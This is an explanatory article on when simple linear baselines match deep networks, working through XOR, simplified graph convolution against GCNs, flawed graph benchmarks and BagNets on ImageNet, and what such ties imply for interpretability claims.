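# When simple linear baselines match deep networks, and what that means for interpretability claims

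## Linear models, deep networks and what a baseline tests

A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each of its inputs by a fixed weight and adding up the results. A deep network passes the same inputs through several layers of computation and can represent patterns that no weighted sum can. Deep networks have displaced simpler methods for most work on images and language, and scientists increasingly use them on their own data. On many standard tests, though, a linear model scores as well as a deep network, or nearly as well. This matters for interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because an elaborate explanation of a network seems less convincing when a weighted sum predicts about as well on the same data. How much less convincing depends on the kind of linear model and on what the explanation is about.

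### Weighted sums and where they fail

A spam filter makes a convenient example. Every email reaches it as a list of numbers, such as the count of exclamation marks, or a 1 if the sender is in the address book and a 0 if not. These numbers are the features, x₁ to x_D. The label is the answer to predict, here spam or not spam. A linear model gives the email a score:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D + b

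Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b (the bias) until the scores fit a set of emails with known labels. To give a yes-or-no answer, the filter marks every email with z ≥ 0 as spam.

Logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no questions, converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 2 becomes 88% and a score of −2 becomes 12%. The curve bends, but only after the adding-up is over. A higher z always means a higher p, so the ranking of emails from least to most suspicious stays the same. Turned around, the formula reads ln(p / (1 − p)) = z, which means that the logarithm of the odds is the weighted sum itself. One more exclamation mark therefore moves the log-odds by the same amount in every email, whoever sent it. (With more than two classes, the model computes one score per class, and a function named softmax turns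 the scores into probabilities that sum to one.)

That fixed contribution per feature is also the weakness of linear models. The textbook example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has the label 1 when exactly one of them is 1. In *Lecture 1, Part 2* of his machine learning course notes, Roger Grosse proves geometrically that no linear classifier can get all four cases right. The same proof works with scores. A correct model would need z ≥ 0 at (0,1) and (1,0), and z < 0 at (0,0) and (1,1). But a linear score at the midpoint of two points is the average of their scores, and (0.5, 0.5) is the midpoint of both pairs, so its score would have to be both negative and non-negative. The best linear model gets three of the four cases right.

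Grosse follows XOR with an example closer to real use. Two patterns, A and B, each light up 4 of 16 pixels and can slide to any of 16 positions, wrapping around at the edges. Averaged over all its positions, each pattern becomes the same uniform grey image, with every pixel at 0.25. A linear model that recognized every A and every B would have to put this average image in both classes. No choice of weights on raw pixels can therefore separate the two patterns, which is a serious limit for any system that has to recognize objects wherever they appear.

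There is a cheap way out of XOR, and much of what follows turns on it. Add a third feature, the product x₁x₂, and use the score

z = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5

This gives −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 on the four cases, all of them correct. The model is still a weighted sum fitted by the same procedure, and only the list of inputs has changed. But it is hard to know which feature to add, and Grosse concedes that he had no systematic way of choosing this one. Adding every candidate is rarely practical, because even a 28 × 28 grayscale image has 784 pixels, which yield about 81 million powers and products up to the third degree.

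### Layers

A deep network learns its features during training. It alternates linear steps with a nonlinear function φ, which it applies to each number separately:

h₁ = φ(W₁x + b₁)
h₂ = φ(W₂h₁ + b₂)
y = W₃h₂ + b₃

Each W is a table of weights (a matrix), each b is a list of biases, and h₁ and h₂ are the hidden layers. The function φ is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

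Everything depends on φ. Leave it out, and two layers become

y = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂
 = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is a single linear layer with weights W₂W₁. The same step repeated collapses a hundred linear layers into one. One exercise in D2L's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of an online textbook, is to prove that extra linear layers never add expressive power, and to find a case where they take some away. A middle layer with a single unit is such a case, because all the information about the input then has to squeeze through one number.

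With φ in place, XOR needs only two hidden units. Grosse's *Lecture 2, Part 1* gives a design in which one unit switches on when at least one input is 1, another switches on when both are, and the output is 1 when only the first unit is on. The last hidden layer of any such network can be treated as a list of features, and the output layer as a linear model on them. So the final step of nearly every deep classifier is a linear model on some features, but training has shaped those features too.

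ReLU networks are also closer to linear models than is often assumed. As long as the same units remain above zero, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights change only when a change in the input moves a unit across zero. How far a trained network departs from a linear model therefore depends on how much these changes affect its outputs on the data at hand, which has to be measured.

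### Scores, floors and baselines

Researchers compare models by fitting them on one set of examples, the training set, and scoring them on a separate set, the test set. A benchmark is a dataset with an agreed split into training and test sets and an agreed way of scoring. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples the model labels correctly.

Accuracy can be misleading. If 95 emails in 100 are legitimate, a spam filter that lets everything through is 95% accurate but useless. A common alternative is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of spam that the filter catches against the share of legitimate mail that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if two spam emails score 0.9 and 0.4, and three legitimate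 ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the spam scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one spam and one legitimate email, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.0, and coin flips give 0.5. The filter that lets everything through also has an AUC of 0.5, since it gives all emails the same score and ties count half. Google's *Classification* lesson recommends AUC for comparing two models as long as the classes are roughly balanced.

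A rule like "let everything through" is a trivial predictor: it returns a constant or applies a fixed guess, and it marks the floor of useful performance. A baseline is a more serious opponent, a simple method that a complex one ought to beat if its complexity is earning anything. Leaving the baseline out has real costs. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, point to numerous cases in the physical and life sciences where apparent progress from deep learning turned out to be an artifact of missing baselines. They score a simple model by how much of the distance between floor and network it covers:

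share recovered = (baseline − trivial) / (deep network − trivial)

How close a near-tie looks depends heavily on the floor. If a network has an AUC of 0.85, a linear model has 0.82 and the floor is 0.5, the linear model achieves 91% of the network's improvement over the floor. If their accuracies are 97% and 96% and the floor is 95%, the linear model achieves only half of that improvement, although the two models are just one percentage point apart.

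All of these numbers measure performance on data like the training data, because researchers usually split one collection at random. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) stress that this leaves a lot untested. A random split of one hospital's records, for example, cannot show whether a rule still works at another hospital or in another year. Lin, Hou and colleagues prove a result for an idealized case in which two hospitals have the same distribution of inputs and the same linear pattern, and differ only in the nonlinear remainder. If less than half of the first hospital's nonlinear pattern carries over to the second, the linear model has lower squared error at the second, even though the flexible model was better at the first. The flexible model does better when the nonlinear pattern is stable, and a linear model offers no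 protection when the linear pattern changes. A tie on a random split therefore doesn't show which model would do better elsewhere.

### Three kinds of linear baseline

Researchers use the phrase "linear baseline" for at least three different things, and they differ in how much nonlinear work they can conceal.

The simplest linear model is linear in the raw input, such as pixel values, word counts or the columns of a hospital's database. It only computes a weighted sum of these inputs and converts the result to a probability. But raw inputs can already contain nonlinear calculations. A medical record may list body mass index, for example, which is weight divided by the square of height. Lin and colleagues define "linear" relative to a fixed set of input features, and note that a different set changes what counts as linear. This hardly matters for pixels, but it may matter a great deal for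 a table of quantities that experts have spent decades refining.

A model on fixed features transforms the input in a way that isn't trained on the task, then fits a weighted sum to the result. The XOR solution with x₁x₂ is a small example. All the nonlinearity is in the transformation, which can be as elaborate as the designer likes and can even include the output of another network, as long as that network was trained on a different task. If such a model ties with a deep network, that is evidence that the deep network did not need to learn its features from this task's labels, but not that the task is linear in the pixels or the words. Trying fifty transformations and keeping the one with the best score is also a weaker form of training, because the designer is fitting the features by hand.

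A linearized network is made from the deep network itself, for example by deleting the nonlinear steps and training what is left. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) did this with a network for graph data, which left a fixed averaging step followed by logistic regression. By the collapse shown above, a network simplified this way can't learn nonlinear features. It does keep the original's pattern of which inputs are combined with which, and that pattern may account for a good part of a network's success.

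The other way is to keep the network and replace it with its first-order approximation around some given weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The expression f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀) approximates a network near the weights θ₀, where ∇f lists how much the output would change for a small change in each weight. The expression is linear in the weights θ, so fitting it is a linear problem, but it is generally not linear in the input x. Computing ∇f for an email or an image requires running the original network with all its nonlinear functions. If θ₀ is a random starting point, the result is a linear model on a large set of fixed, nonlinear features. If θ₀ comes from a network already trained on the task, the features contain what that training found, and it is hard to call the result a simple baseline.

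### Claims about the world, the network and the tool

Suppose a hospital has a deep network that predicts kidney failure from patients' blood tests and records. After studying the network, a doctor concludes that high blood pressure combined with a certain drug causes the failure. This is a claim about the world, and its truth doesn't depend on the network. An engineer concludes that the network multiplies an internal signal for blood pressure by an internal signal for the drug. This is a claim about the network, and it can be true even if the doctor is wrong. The developer of the software that located those signals concludes that the method recovers what networks represent. This is a claim about a tool, and one network is weak evidence for it. In practice, people move between these claims without noticing, and treat what a network attends to as a finding about a disease.

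Suppose a logistic regression on the same records predicts as well as the network. The doctor can then no longer cite the network's score as evidence of an interaction between pressure and drug, because a model with no interaction does equally well. The interaction may still exist, and Lin and colleagues show how imperfect measurement can hide this kind of nonlinearity. Suppose the patient's true state and the recorded measurement both follow a bell curve, with correlation r between them, and the true relation between state and outcome is split into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts. When only the measurement is available, the part of degree k shrinks by a factor of r^k. At r = 0.5, the linear part keeps half its size and the cubic part an eighth. A strongly curved relation can therefore produce a prediction problem that looks nearly linear, although a relation with no linear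 part will not gain one. The same gap between predicting well and knowing the mechanism appears in scientific disputes, including one over where earthquake aftershocks occur.

The tie is less direct evidence about the engineer's claim, because it compares scores and the claim is about how the network computes its output. This section's formulas include two perfect solutions to XOR, one using the sum with the product feature and the other using the pair of hidden units. They give the same outputs on all four XOR inputs but compute them differently, and they can disagree on other inputs. If the hidden units switch on when x₁ + x₂ reaches 0.5 and 1.5, then at (0.7, 0.7) the network outputs 1 and the product formula outputs 0. A hospital network that ties a logistic regression may be computing roughly the same weighted sum, or it may be multiplying signals as the engineer believes, without improving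 its score on this test set.

The software author's claim is even further from what the baseline tests. Checking whether a method describes networks correctly requires comparing its output with what is inside them, and a tie between a linear model and a deep network on kidney failure doesn't involve that comparison. The method could be right or wrong about a network whether or not a linear model performs as well.

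## Graphs: when averaging over neighbours is enough

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, with links between some pairs of them. In Cora, a small and long-used dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the links are citations. Each paper also has 1,433 features that record which words it contains. The usual task is node classification, in which a model learns from 140 papers with known topics and predicts the topics of others. A paper's words help predict its topic, and so do its citations, because papers mostly cite work in their own field. Graph neural networks use both. They also provide one of the clearest cases in which removing the nonlinear steps from a popular deep network barely reduced its accuracy, at least on the datasets that had made the network popular.

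### From a graph network to a linear model

The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling published in 2017, repeats three steps in every layer. Each node averages its features with those of its neighbours. A matrix of trained weights, the same for every node, turns these averages into new features. The last step is a ReLU. For layer k, this is

H⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(S H⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ Θ⁽ᵏ⁾)

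Here H⁽ᵏ⁾ has one row per node, H⁽⁰⁾ is the original table of features X, and Θ⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the trained weights. The matrix S does the averaging. If node i has dᵢ neighbours, then

Sᵢⱼ = 1 / √((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1))

whenever i and j are neighbours or the same node, and 0 otherwise. The "+ 1" treats each node as its own neighbour (a self-loop), so that it keeps part of its own features. Dividing by both counts, known as symmetric normalization, limits the influence of nodes with very many links. The weights don't add up to exactly 1, so "average" is slightly loose. In the last layer, softmax replaces the ReLU.

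Without S, a GCN would be an ordinary deep network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), that processes one node at a time. With S, extra layers do two jobs. They build more complex features, and they bring in information from further away, since in the second layer a node averages over neighbours that have already averaged over theirs. Wu and colleagues guessed that most of the benefit came from the averaging. They deleted every ReLU and kept the final softmax:

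softmax(S … S S X Θ⁽¹⁾ Θ⁽²⁾ … Θ⁽ᴷ⁾) = softmax(Sᴷ X Θ)

As in any network without nonlinear steps, the K weight matrices multiply out to a single matrix Θ. The resulting linearized network is called simple graph convolution, or SGC. Sᴷ depends only on the links, so a program can compute SᴷX once, before training. Training is then plain logistic regression on these fixed features.

Take a path of three nodes, A–B–C, with one feature that is 1 at A and 0 elsewhere. Counting self-loops, A has two links, B three and C two, so

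S =
0.5  0.408  0
0.408  0.333  0.408
0  0.408  0.5

Sx = (0.5, 0.408, 0)
S²x ≈ (0.417, 0.340, 0.167)

After one step B has some of A's value, and after two steps so does C, although C has no link to A. With K = 2, the classifier receives only the last three numbers. A linear yes-or-no classifier can put its threshold between A and B or between B and C, so it can separate nodes near A from nodes further away. It can't pick out B alone, because B's value lies between the other two. It also gets no information about how a value arose, so an isolated fourth node whose own feature was 0.167 would get the same score as C.

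The same example shows why Sᴷ is a smoothing filter, which signal engineers call a low-pass filter. Any set of values on this path is a sum of three patterns, and multiplying by S rescales each by a fixed factor. The pattern in which all three nodes have similar values keeps its full size. The pattern in which A and C have opposite values shrinks to a half. The pattern in which B has the opposite sign to both its neighbours shrinks to a sixth and flips sign. After two steps the factors are 1, 1/4 and 1/36, so mostly the pattern of similar values remains.

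On a general graph the factors are (1 − λ)ᴷ, where λ is larger for patterns that vary more from neighbour to neighbour. Training can't change these factors. Wu and colleagues prove that self-loops reduce the largest λ. Without self-loops, the pattern on the path that sets B against its neighbours would never shrink. More smoothing isn't always better, because as K grows the values at A and C both approach 0.286, and the information about which end had the feature disappears.

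### What the ReLUs were worth

Wu and colleagues compared SGC with GCNs, or with larger models built around a GCN, on a range of tasks. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | SGC | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | topic of a paper | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Citeseer | topic of a paper | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| Pubmed | topic of a paper | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| 20NG | topic of a newsgroup post | 88.5 | 87.9 |
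| MR | whether a film review is positive | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| TWITTER-WORLD | home location of a user | 54.1 | 53.6 |
| TACRED | relation between two names in a sentence | 67.0 | 66.4 |

SGC scored slightly higher on four of the five text classification datasets, all except MR, and trained up to 84 times faster.

The three citation results are weaker evidence than they look. Each test set has 1,000 papers, so every score has a standard error of more than a percentage point, at least as large as the gaps between SGC and GCN. The training sets have only 140, 120 and 60 labelled papers, which favours a model with few weights. Wu and colleagues attribute SGC's lead on Citeseer to less overfitting. In the same experiments, a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, reached 83.3% on Cora and 72.6% on Citeseer.

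Reddit, a graph of 233,000 posts, is a harder test because 152,000 of them are available for training. SGC scored 94.9 on micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each post belongs to one community. The full GCN ran out of memory, so there is no direct comparison. Two versions of it that train on samples of the graph scored 93.0 and 93.7 in their original papers, while three other graph networks scored 95.0, 95.4 and 96.4. The best of these makes about 30% fewer errors than SGC. But a graph network with random, untrained weights scored 93.3 with a logistic regression on top, which fits the view that averaging accounts for most of the accuracy on this dataset.

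SGC clearly lost to stronger networks when the label belonged to a whole graph, such as a molecule. On the datasets NCI1 and COLLAB it matched its GCN counterpart, with 71.0% and 76.2%, but fell far behind the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which can distinguish some graph structures that a GCN confuses. On QM8, where the task is to predict quantum-chemical properties of molecules, its average error was 0.03, against 0.01 for more advanced networks. Some of its wins also used nonlinear components. The TACRED model runs a recurrent network before the graph step, and an experiment on recognizing unseen image categories needed an MLP before it.

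Wu and colleagues conclude that the power of GCNs probably comes mainly from repeated averaging. That seems right for a GCN's accuracy on Cora, and anyone who explains this accuracy by elaborate nonlinear features has a simpler explanation to rule out. The tie is weaker evidence about nonlinearity in general. In *Graph-adaptive Rectified Linear Unit for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) object that removing the ReLUs sacrifices the efficiency that depth brings. They also point out that a standard ReLU does not take the graph into account, which may be why it contributes so little. They propose an activation function whose shape depends on the links and report that it improves several graph networks.

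### When smoothing removes the signal

SGC relies on homophily, the tendency of neighbours to share a label. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of the opposite, heterophily: fraudsters often transact with honest customers, and most links in a dating network join people of opposite genders. Averaging mixes the features of honest customers into those of a fraudster. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) warns that on such graphs, a graph model used carelessly can do worse than a classifier that ignores the links.

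Averaging over neighbours does measurable damage on Roman-Empire, one of the datasets that Platonov and colleagues introduced. Its nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article, its links join words that are adjacent or grammatically related, and its labels are the words' syntactic roles. *Diffusing to the Top* (2024) reports accuracies of 39.1% for SGC, 48.9% for a GCN and 66.2% for an MLP with no graph. The links can still help, since GraphSAGE uses them and reaches 78.1%. It keeps a node's own features apart from the average of its neighbours' and learns separate weights for the two, so it can use the neighbours as context without blurring the word's own features. Platonov and colleagues found that adding this separation consistently improved other networks on heterophilous graphs.

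Part of SGC's trouble here is the fixed filter rather than linearity. Pasa, Navarin and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Graph Convolutional Networks*, replace SᴷX with a learned combination:

softmax((α₀X + α₁LX + … + αₖLᵏX) Θ)

The graph Laplacian, L, measures how much each node differs from its neighbours, and training chooses the α's along with Θ. Each score is still a weighted sum of features, but the model can now subtract the features of a node's neighbours as well as add them. A poor result for SGC on a heterophilous graph therefore doesn't show that every linear model would do poorly on it.

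For other labels, no weighted sum works, whatever the choice of Θ. If a node belongs to a class when exactly one of two smoothed features is high, for example, the problem is XOR again. The remedy is to smooth first and then apply a nonlinear network, a design that *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs using Graph Neural Networks* (2026) analyses mathematically. This works only if the smoothing has preserved the relevant information. Suppose a node has two neighbours, one with features (1, 1) and the other with (0, 0). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is also the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the label depends on whether a single neighbour has both features, no later step can recover it from the average, so the model needs a nonlinear step before averaging.

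*Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) compares a model that averages linearly with versions that apply nonlinear functions inside the averaging. All of them end in an MLP. At least one nonlinear version beat the linear one on every dataset, by 11 points on Wisconsin, a graph of university web pages. Because several nonlinear functions were tried, a small win on each dataset is less surprising. Wisconsin also has at most 251 pages, so a gap of 11 points amounts to a handful of test examples. The experiment supports the idea that nonlinearity inside the averaging can help, but it is poor evidence of how much.

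### Does the graph matter?

SGC keeps the graph and drops the nonlinear steps. In *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, Katsman, Lou and Gilbert (2024) did the opposite, training an MLP on each node's features and ignoring the links. On Amazon Computers, where nodes are products and links join products that customers buy together, an earlier paper had reported 44.9% accuracy for the MLP. Carefully tuning its training settings raised this to 82.6%, the same as the published GCN score. On Coauthor Physics, the tuned MLP reached 94.8%, ahead of the GCN's 92.8%. Katsman and colleagues conclude that the graph helps little on five of seven standard datasets. Cora is one of the two exceptions, with 69.4% for the MLP and 81.3% for the GCN.

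This comparison is uneven because Katsman and colleagues tuned the MLP but copied the graph networks' scores from older papers. On PubMed, the copied scores cluster around 80% and 90%, which suggests that the older papers used different training sets and makes the MLP's 86.8% hard to interpret. Their follow-up on Amazon Computers is fairer because they tuned both the MLP and the GCN. The GCN led by more than 30 points when the models used only 100 of the 767 product features, but by just under six when they used all of them. The GCN's score hardly changed while the MLP's rose, so the extra features evidently contain much of the information that the links provide. The links are therefore informative but largely redundant with the features, though they still add a few points to a well-tuned model's score. On Cora, by contrast, the gap stayed between 15 and 20 points.

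A more drastic test keeps the network unchanged but gives it the wrong graph. *Position* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025), which argues that poor benchmarks will make graph learning irrelevant, ran this test on three molecular datasets. The nodes are atoms, and the links are normally chemical bonds. The test replaced the bonds with a Cayley graph, a regular pattern of links unrelated to the molecule's chemistry. The table gives the AUC times 100, so random guessing would score 50. The first number in each pair is for the real bonds and the second is for the Cayley graph.

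| Network | MOLHIV | MOLBBBP | MOLBACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links at all | 63.8 | 64.9 | 51.8 |
| GraphConv | 68.2 / 67.9 | 64.1 / 61.6 | 63.2 / 56.9 |
| GIN | 69.7 / 68.6 | 66.7 / 58.4 | 53.4 / 56.9 |
| GAT | 67.2 / 67.8 | 66.6 / 60.3 | 53.2 / 62.8 |

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues count five of nine experiments in which the substitute matched or beat the real graph. The substitute's average was higher in three, and the other two are presumably the near-ties on MOLHIV. Each average covers only three runs, and on MOLBACE the runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.4 for GIN on the substitute. Several of the MOLBACE scores are also close to chance, and a tie between two models that have learned almost nothing is uninformative. On MOLBBBP, the real bonds gave better results in all three experiments.

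On MOLHIV, the real and substitute graphs scored about the same, and both beat having no links by at least three points. One explanation is that these networks benefit from mixing information between atoms but hardly use the pattern of bonds. If so, an interpretability method that highlights particular bonds may be describing something that contributes little to the network's accuracy.

von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026), in *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, took a broader look, with 26 datasets in which each label belongs to a whole graph. An invariant is a number that stays the same however one names the nodes. The Wiener index, for example, adds up the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes. It is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 for the path A–B–C and 3 for a triangle. von Moos, Alain and Rieck computed many such numbers for each graph and added features that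 they had summed over neighbours, without any training or nonlinear functions. They then fitted XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

On three collections of datasets, this baseline was not significantly worse than the best published method, and on new datasets about maximum flow through a network it beat every reported model by a wide margin. It did badly on electronic circuits and on CIFAR10, a set of photographs converted to graphs, where every graph is the same grid of pixels and the invariants carry no information. These results suggest that many of the tasks need no learned way of passing information along links, the part of a graph network that researchers work hardest to improve. They don't show that the tasks are linear, because the baseline uses decision trees, which are nonlinear. von Moos and colleagues tested no node classification tasks, so the results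 don't cover datasets like Cora.

Some benchmarks have simpler defects. Platonov and colleagues found that more than half the nodes in squirrel and chameleon, two popular graphs of Wikipedia articles, are duplicates with the same links and the same web traffic, which the model has to predict. Copies appear in both the training and test sets, so a network can score well by matching them. Removing the duplicates from squirrel moved the FSGNN model from first place with 68.9% to tenth with 35.9%. On the cleaned chameleon data, an ordinary network with SGC's smoothed features as extra input came second of 17 models, although the margins were small compared with the variation between runs.

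Such datasets remain in use. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Among papers that report results on Cornell, another small graph of web pages, 57.3% contain no graph method as good as the best known MLP. That comparison favours the MLP, because Ritzert takes its highest score from any paper in any year, and on such a small dataset the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. It is harder to dismiss his finding that 67.1% of the papers reported a significantly lower score for at least one method than had already been published for it. Scores from incompatible experiments may inflate this figure. But the extraction also missed about a third of the results in a hand-checked sample, so some better scores are probably missing from the count.

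### The case for graph networks

Defenders of graph networks can accept most of this and reply that the tests were too easy. Some tasks clearly require the graph. When Katsman and colleagues tested models on predicting missing links instead of labels, the GCN had an AUC of 0.83 on a network of Twitch users and the tuned MLP 0.57. On a Facebook network the scores were 0.91 and 0.50. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, despite their criticism, found something similar on MalNetTiny, a dataset whose graphs record which functions in a program call which others. A model that ignored the links got 20% right, about the same as an untrained network, while two that used them got 83% and 89%.

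These results show the value of links, which SGC also uses. Lagesse and Lelarge (2026) test learned processing more directly in *Graph Alignment for Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks and Learning Positional Encodings*. They copy a graph, change some links, shuffle the nodes and have a network match each node to its original. All nodes have the same feature, so the network can use only the pattern of links. Trained networks differed clearly in performance at medium difficulty, and those that can treat neighbours differently, such as GAT, did better than GCN and GIN. An untrained baseline that describes each node by 64 numbers computed from the graph did poorly.

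Lagesse and Lelarge show that learning to match shuffled nodes, though it may sound artificial, can help with another task. When they gave the learned node descriptions to a different model that predicts a property of molecules in the dataset PCQM4Mv2, its average error fell from 0.236 to 0.133. They didn't test SGC on the matching task. Each node there has only one feature, so SGC would have had only one smoothed number per node to use.

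Whether a linear model matches a deep network also depends on which version of the network it is compared with. Platonov and colleagues added a two-layer MLP after each averaging step of their standard networks, and with it a GCN scored 73.7% on Roman-Empire. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues removed the MLP and a few smaller additions, and the score fell to 44.4%. SGC comes within a few points of the plain version but scores far below the version with the MLP, so matching a GCN may only mean that the GCN was weak. Comparisons between different kinds of deep network have the same problem. *When Design Rules Break* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Luo and colleagues in which well-tuned GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE models matched or beat the newer graph transformers on 17 of 18 node classification benchmarks.

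The field's most celebrated successes are in chemistry and biology, including the discovery of new antibiotics and the prediction of protein structures. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues discuss the protein work as a possible objection to their argument. They reply that it relies on the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and that the links are often secondary, since many of these models connect every atom to all others within some distance. The protein work is a good argument for deep networks on molecules, but a weaker one for deep networks on the flat diagrams of atoms and bonds in the usual benchmarks.

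Some tasks are beyond current graph networks. In *Graph Label Alignment*, Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026) built datasets named Twins, in which every class has the same graphs and the same mix of node features. The classes differ only in which features go with which positions, for instance whether one type of feature sits on the most central nodes or is scattered at random. Standard graph networks, which average all their node descriptions into one summary of the graph, performed near chance, as did a graph transformer. Akula and colleagues attribute this to the summary, which can lose the information about which feature was where. A linear baseline at chance level would match all of these networks, even though the rule that separates the classes is not linear in the features.

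## Images: counting local patches and fixing the features

Photographs are hard for linear models to classify. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes and 50,000 tiny colour photographs for training, a weighted sum of raw pixels classifies only 37.3% of the test images correctly. Deep networks do far better, and researchers have tested restricted versions of them to find out which properties are responsible. A BagNet is a deep network that cannot relate distant parts of an image to each other. A model on fixed features keeps a nonlinear step but uses the labels only to fit the final weighted sum. A linearized network keeps the whole architecture but freezes the features it had before training. All three score surprisingly well on some benchmarks, though none is linear in the pixels.

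### Adding up patches

Before deep learning, the best systems for recognizing objects treated a photograph as a bag of visual words. They counted how often each of many small patterns occurred, regardless of where it appeared, and passed the counts to a classifier. The best of them reached about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.2 million training photographs and 1,000 classes. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the true class is among the model's five best guesses.

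Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well the same idea works when a deep network recognizes the patterns. They started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, and a 3 × 3 layer combines each position with its eight neighbours, so after many layers each output depends on a large region. They replaced most of the 3 × 3 layers with 1 × 1 layers, which process each position separately, so that each output depends on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide of a 224-pixel-wide image.

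For every such patch p, the network computes 2,048 features h(p). A linear classifier turns these into a score for each class, and the model averages the scores over the image:

score for class c = average over all patches p of (v_c · h(p) + b_c)

The weights v_c and the bias b_c are the same for every patch. Grosse's sliding patterns, which no weighted sum of pixels can tell apart, would be easy for a BagNet as long as they fit inside a patch, because h detects a pattern wherever it appears. But a BagNet can't use the relationships between distant parts of an image. In Brendel and Bethge's example, an image of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. The XOR problem would arise again if a class required exactly one of two distant objects to be present.

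The table compares BagNets with VGG-16, a standard network of the time. The accuracy for BagNet-9 is the one quoted in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2021). The last column gives the correlation between each model's class scores and those of VGG-16.

| Model | Width of region behind each score | Top-5 accuracy (%) | Correlation with VGG-16 |
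|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0 | 0.70 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.5 | 0.79 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 87.6 | 0.88 |
| VGG-16 | whole image | 90.1 | 1 |

BagNet-17 matches the top-5 accuracy on ImageNet of AlexNet, the network that began the shift to deep learning in image recognition in 2012. BagNet-33 comes within 2.5 points of VGG-16. Five random guesses would include the right class 0.5% of the time, so BagNet-33 achieves 97% of VGG-16's improvement over guessing, although it makes a quarter more errors. It trailed the best networks of the time by more, since deeper ones such as ResNet-152 outperformed VGG-16. A network can evidently get most of the top-5 score without information about how parts more than 33 pixels apart fit together.

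Only the last step of a BagNet is linear, so this result is not a success for linear models. The model learns h from the labels, and h is a deep nonlinear function of the 3,267 numbers in a 33 × 33 colour patch. The last step shows exactly how much each patch added to each class's score, but why a patch received its score is as hard to explain as the output of any other deep network. A BagNet is also slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second against 570, because it shrinks the image less as it passes through the layers.

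The patch scores are still informative. The strongest patches for the tench, a large fish, often show fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. Text on a T-shirt can count as evidence for a book jacket. Brendel and Bethge also replaced every patch score in BagNet-33 with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. At some thresholds, top-5 accuracy fell by just three to four points, so the model works almost as well when it only counts the patches in favour of each class.

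Brendel and Bethge then compared how BagNets and ordinary networks behave. One test measured whether distant parts of an image interact. If hiding a wheel lowers a BagNet's bicycle score by 2 and hiding the saddle lowers it by 1, hiding both lowers it by exactly 3, as long as they are far enough apart. Brendel and Bethge hid patches covering a quarter of each image, first one at a time and then all together, and checked how closely the sum of the separate effects matched the joint effect. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions.

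Another test masked 100 small squares, together about an eighth of the image, selected using the BagNets' patch scores. With BagNet-17's scores, VGG-16's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.151 and ResNet-152's to 0.371. With DeepLIFT, the best of the four standard methods for finding important pixels in this comparison, the probabilities fell to 0.162 and 0.479, even though DeepLIFT uses the internals of the network being tested. Regions that matter to a BagNet therefore matter to other networks too. But the object usually lies in those regions, and masking it would hurt any competent classifier, so the test is weaker evidence about how the networks combine information from them. BagNet-33 also had high and low accuracy on much the same classes as ordinary networks, but this doesn't show whether they fail on the same images.

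A third test scrambled each image into a texture that kept its local patterns but destroyed the overall shape. People found many of these images hard to recognize, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The comparison favours the network, because the scrambling algorithm preserves statistics of a network's hidden activations rather than the things people look for. The algorithm also fails on ResNets and DenseNets, and nobody fully understands why. Brendel and Bethge conclude that many ImageNet networks at least partly follow a strategy like a BagNet's. Their evidence is good for VGG-16 but weaker for deeper networks.

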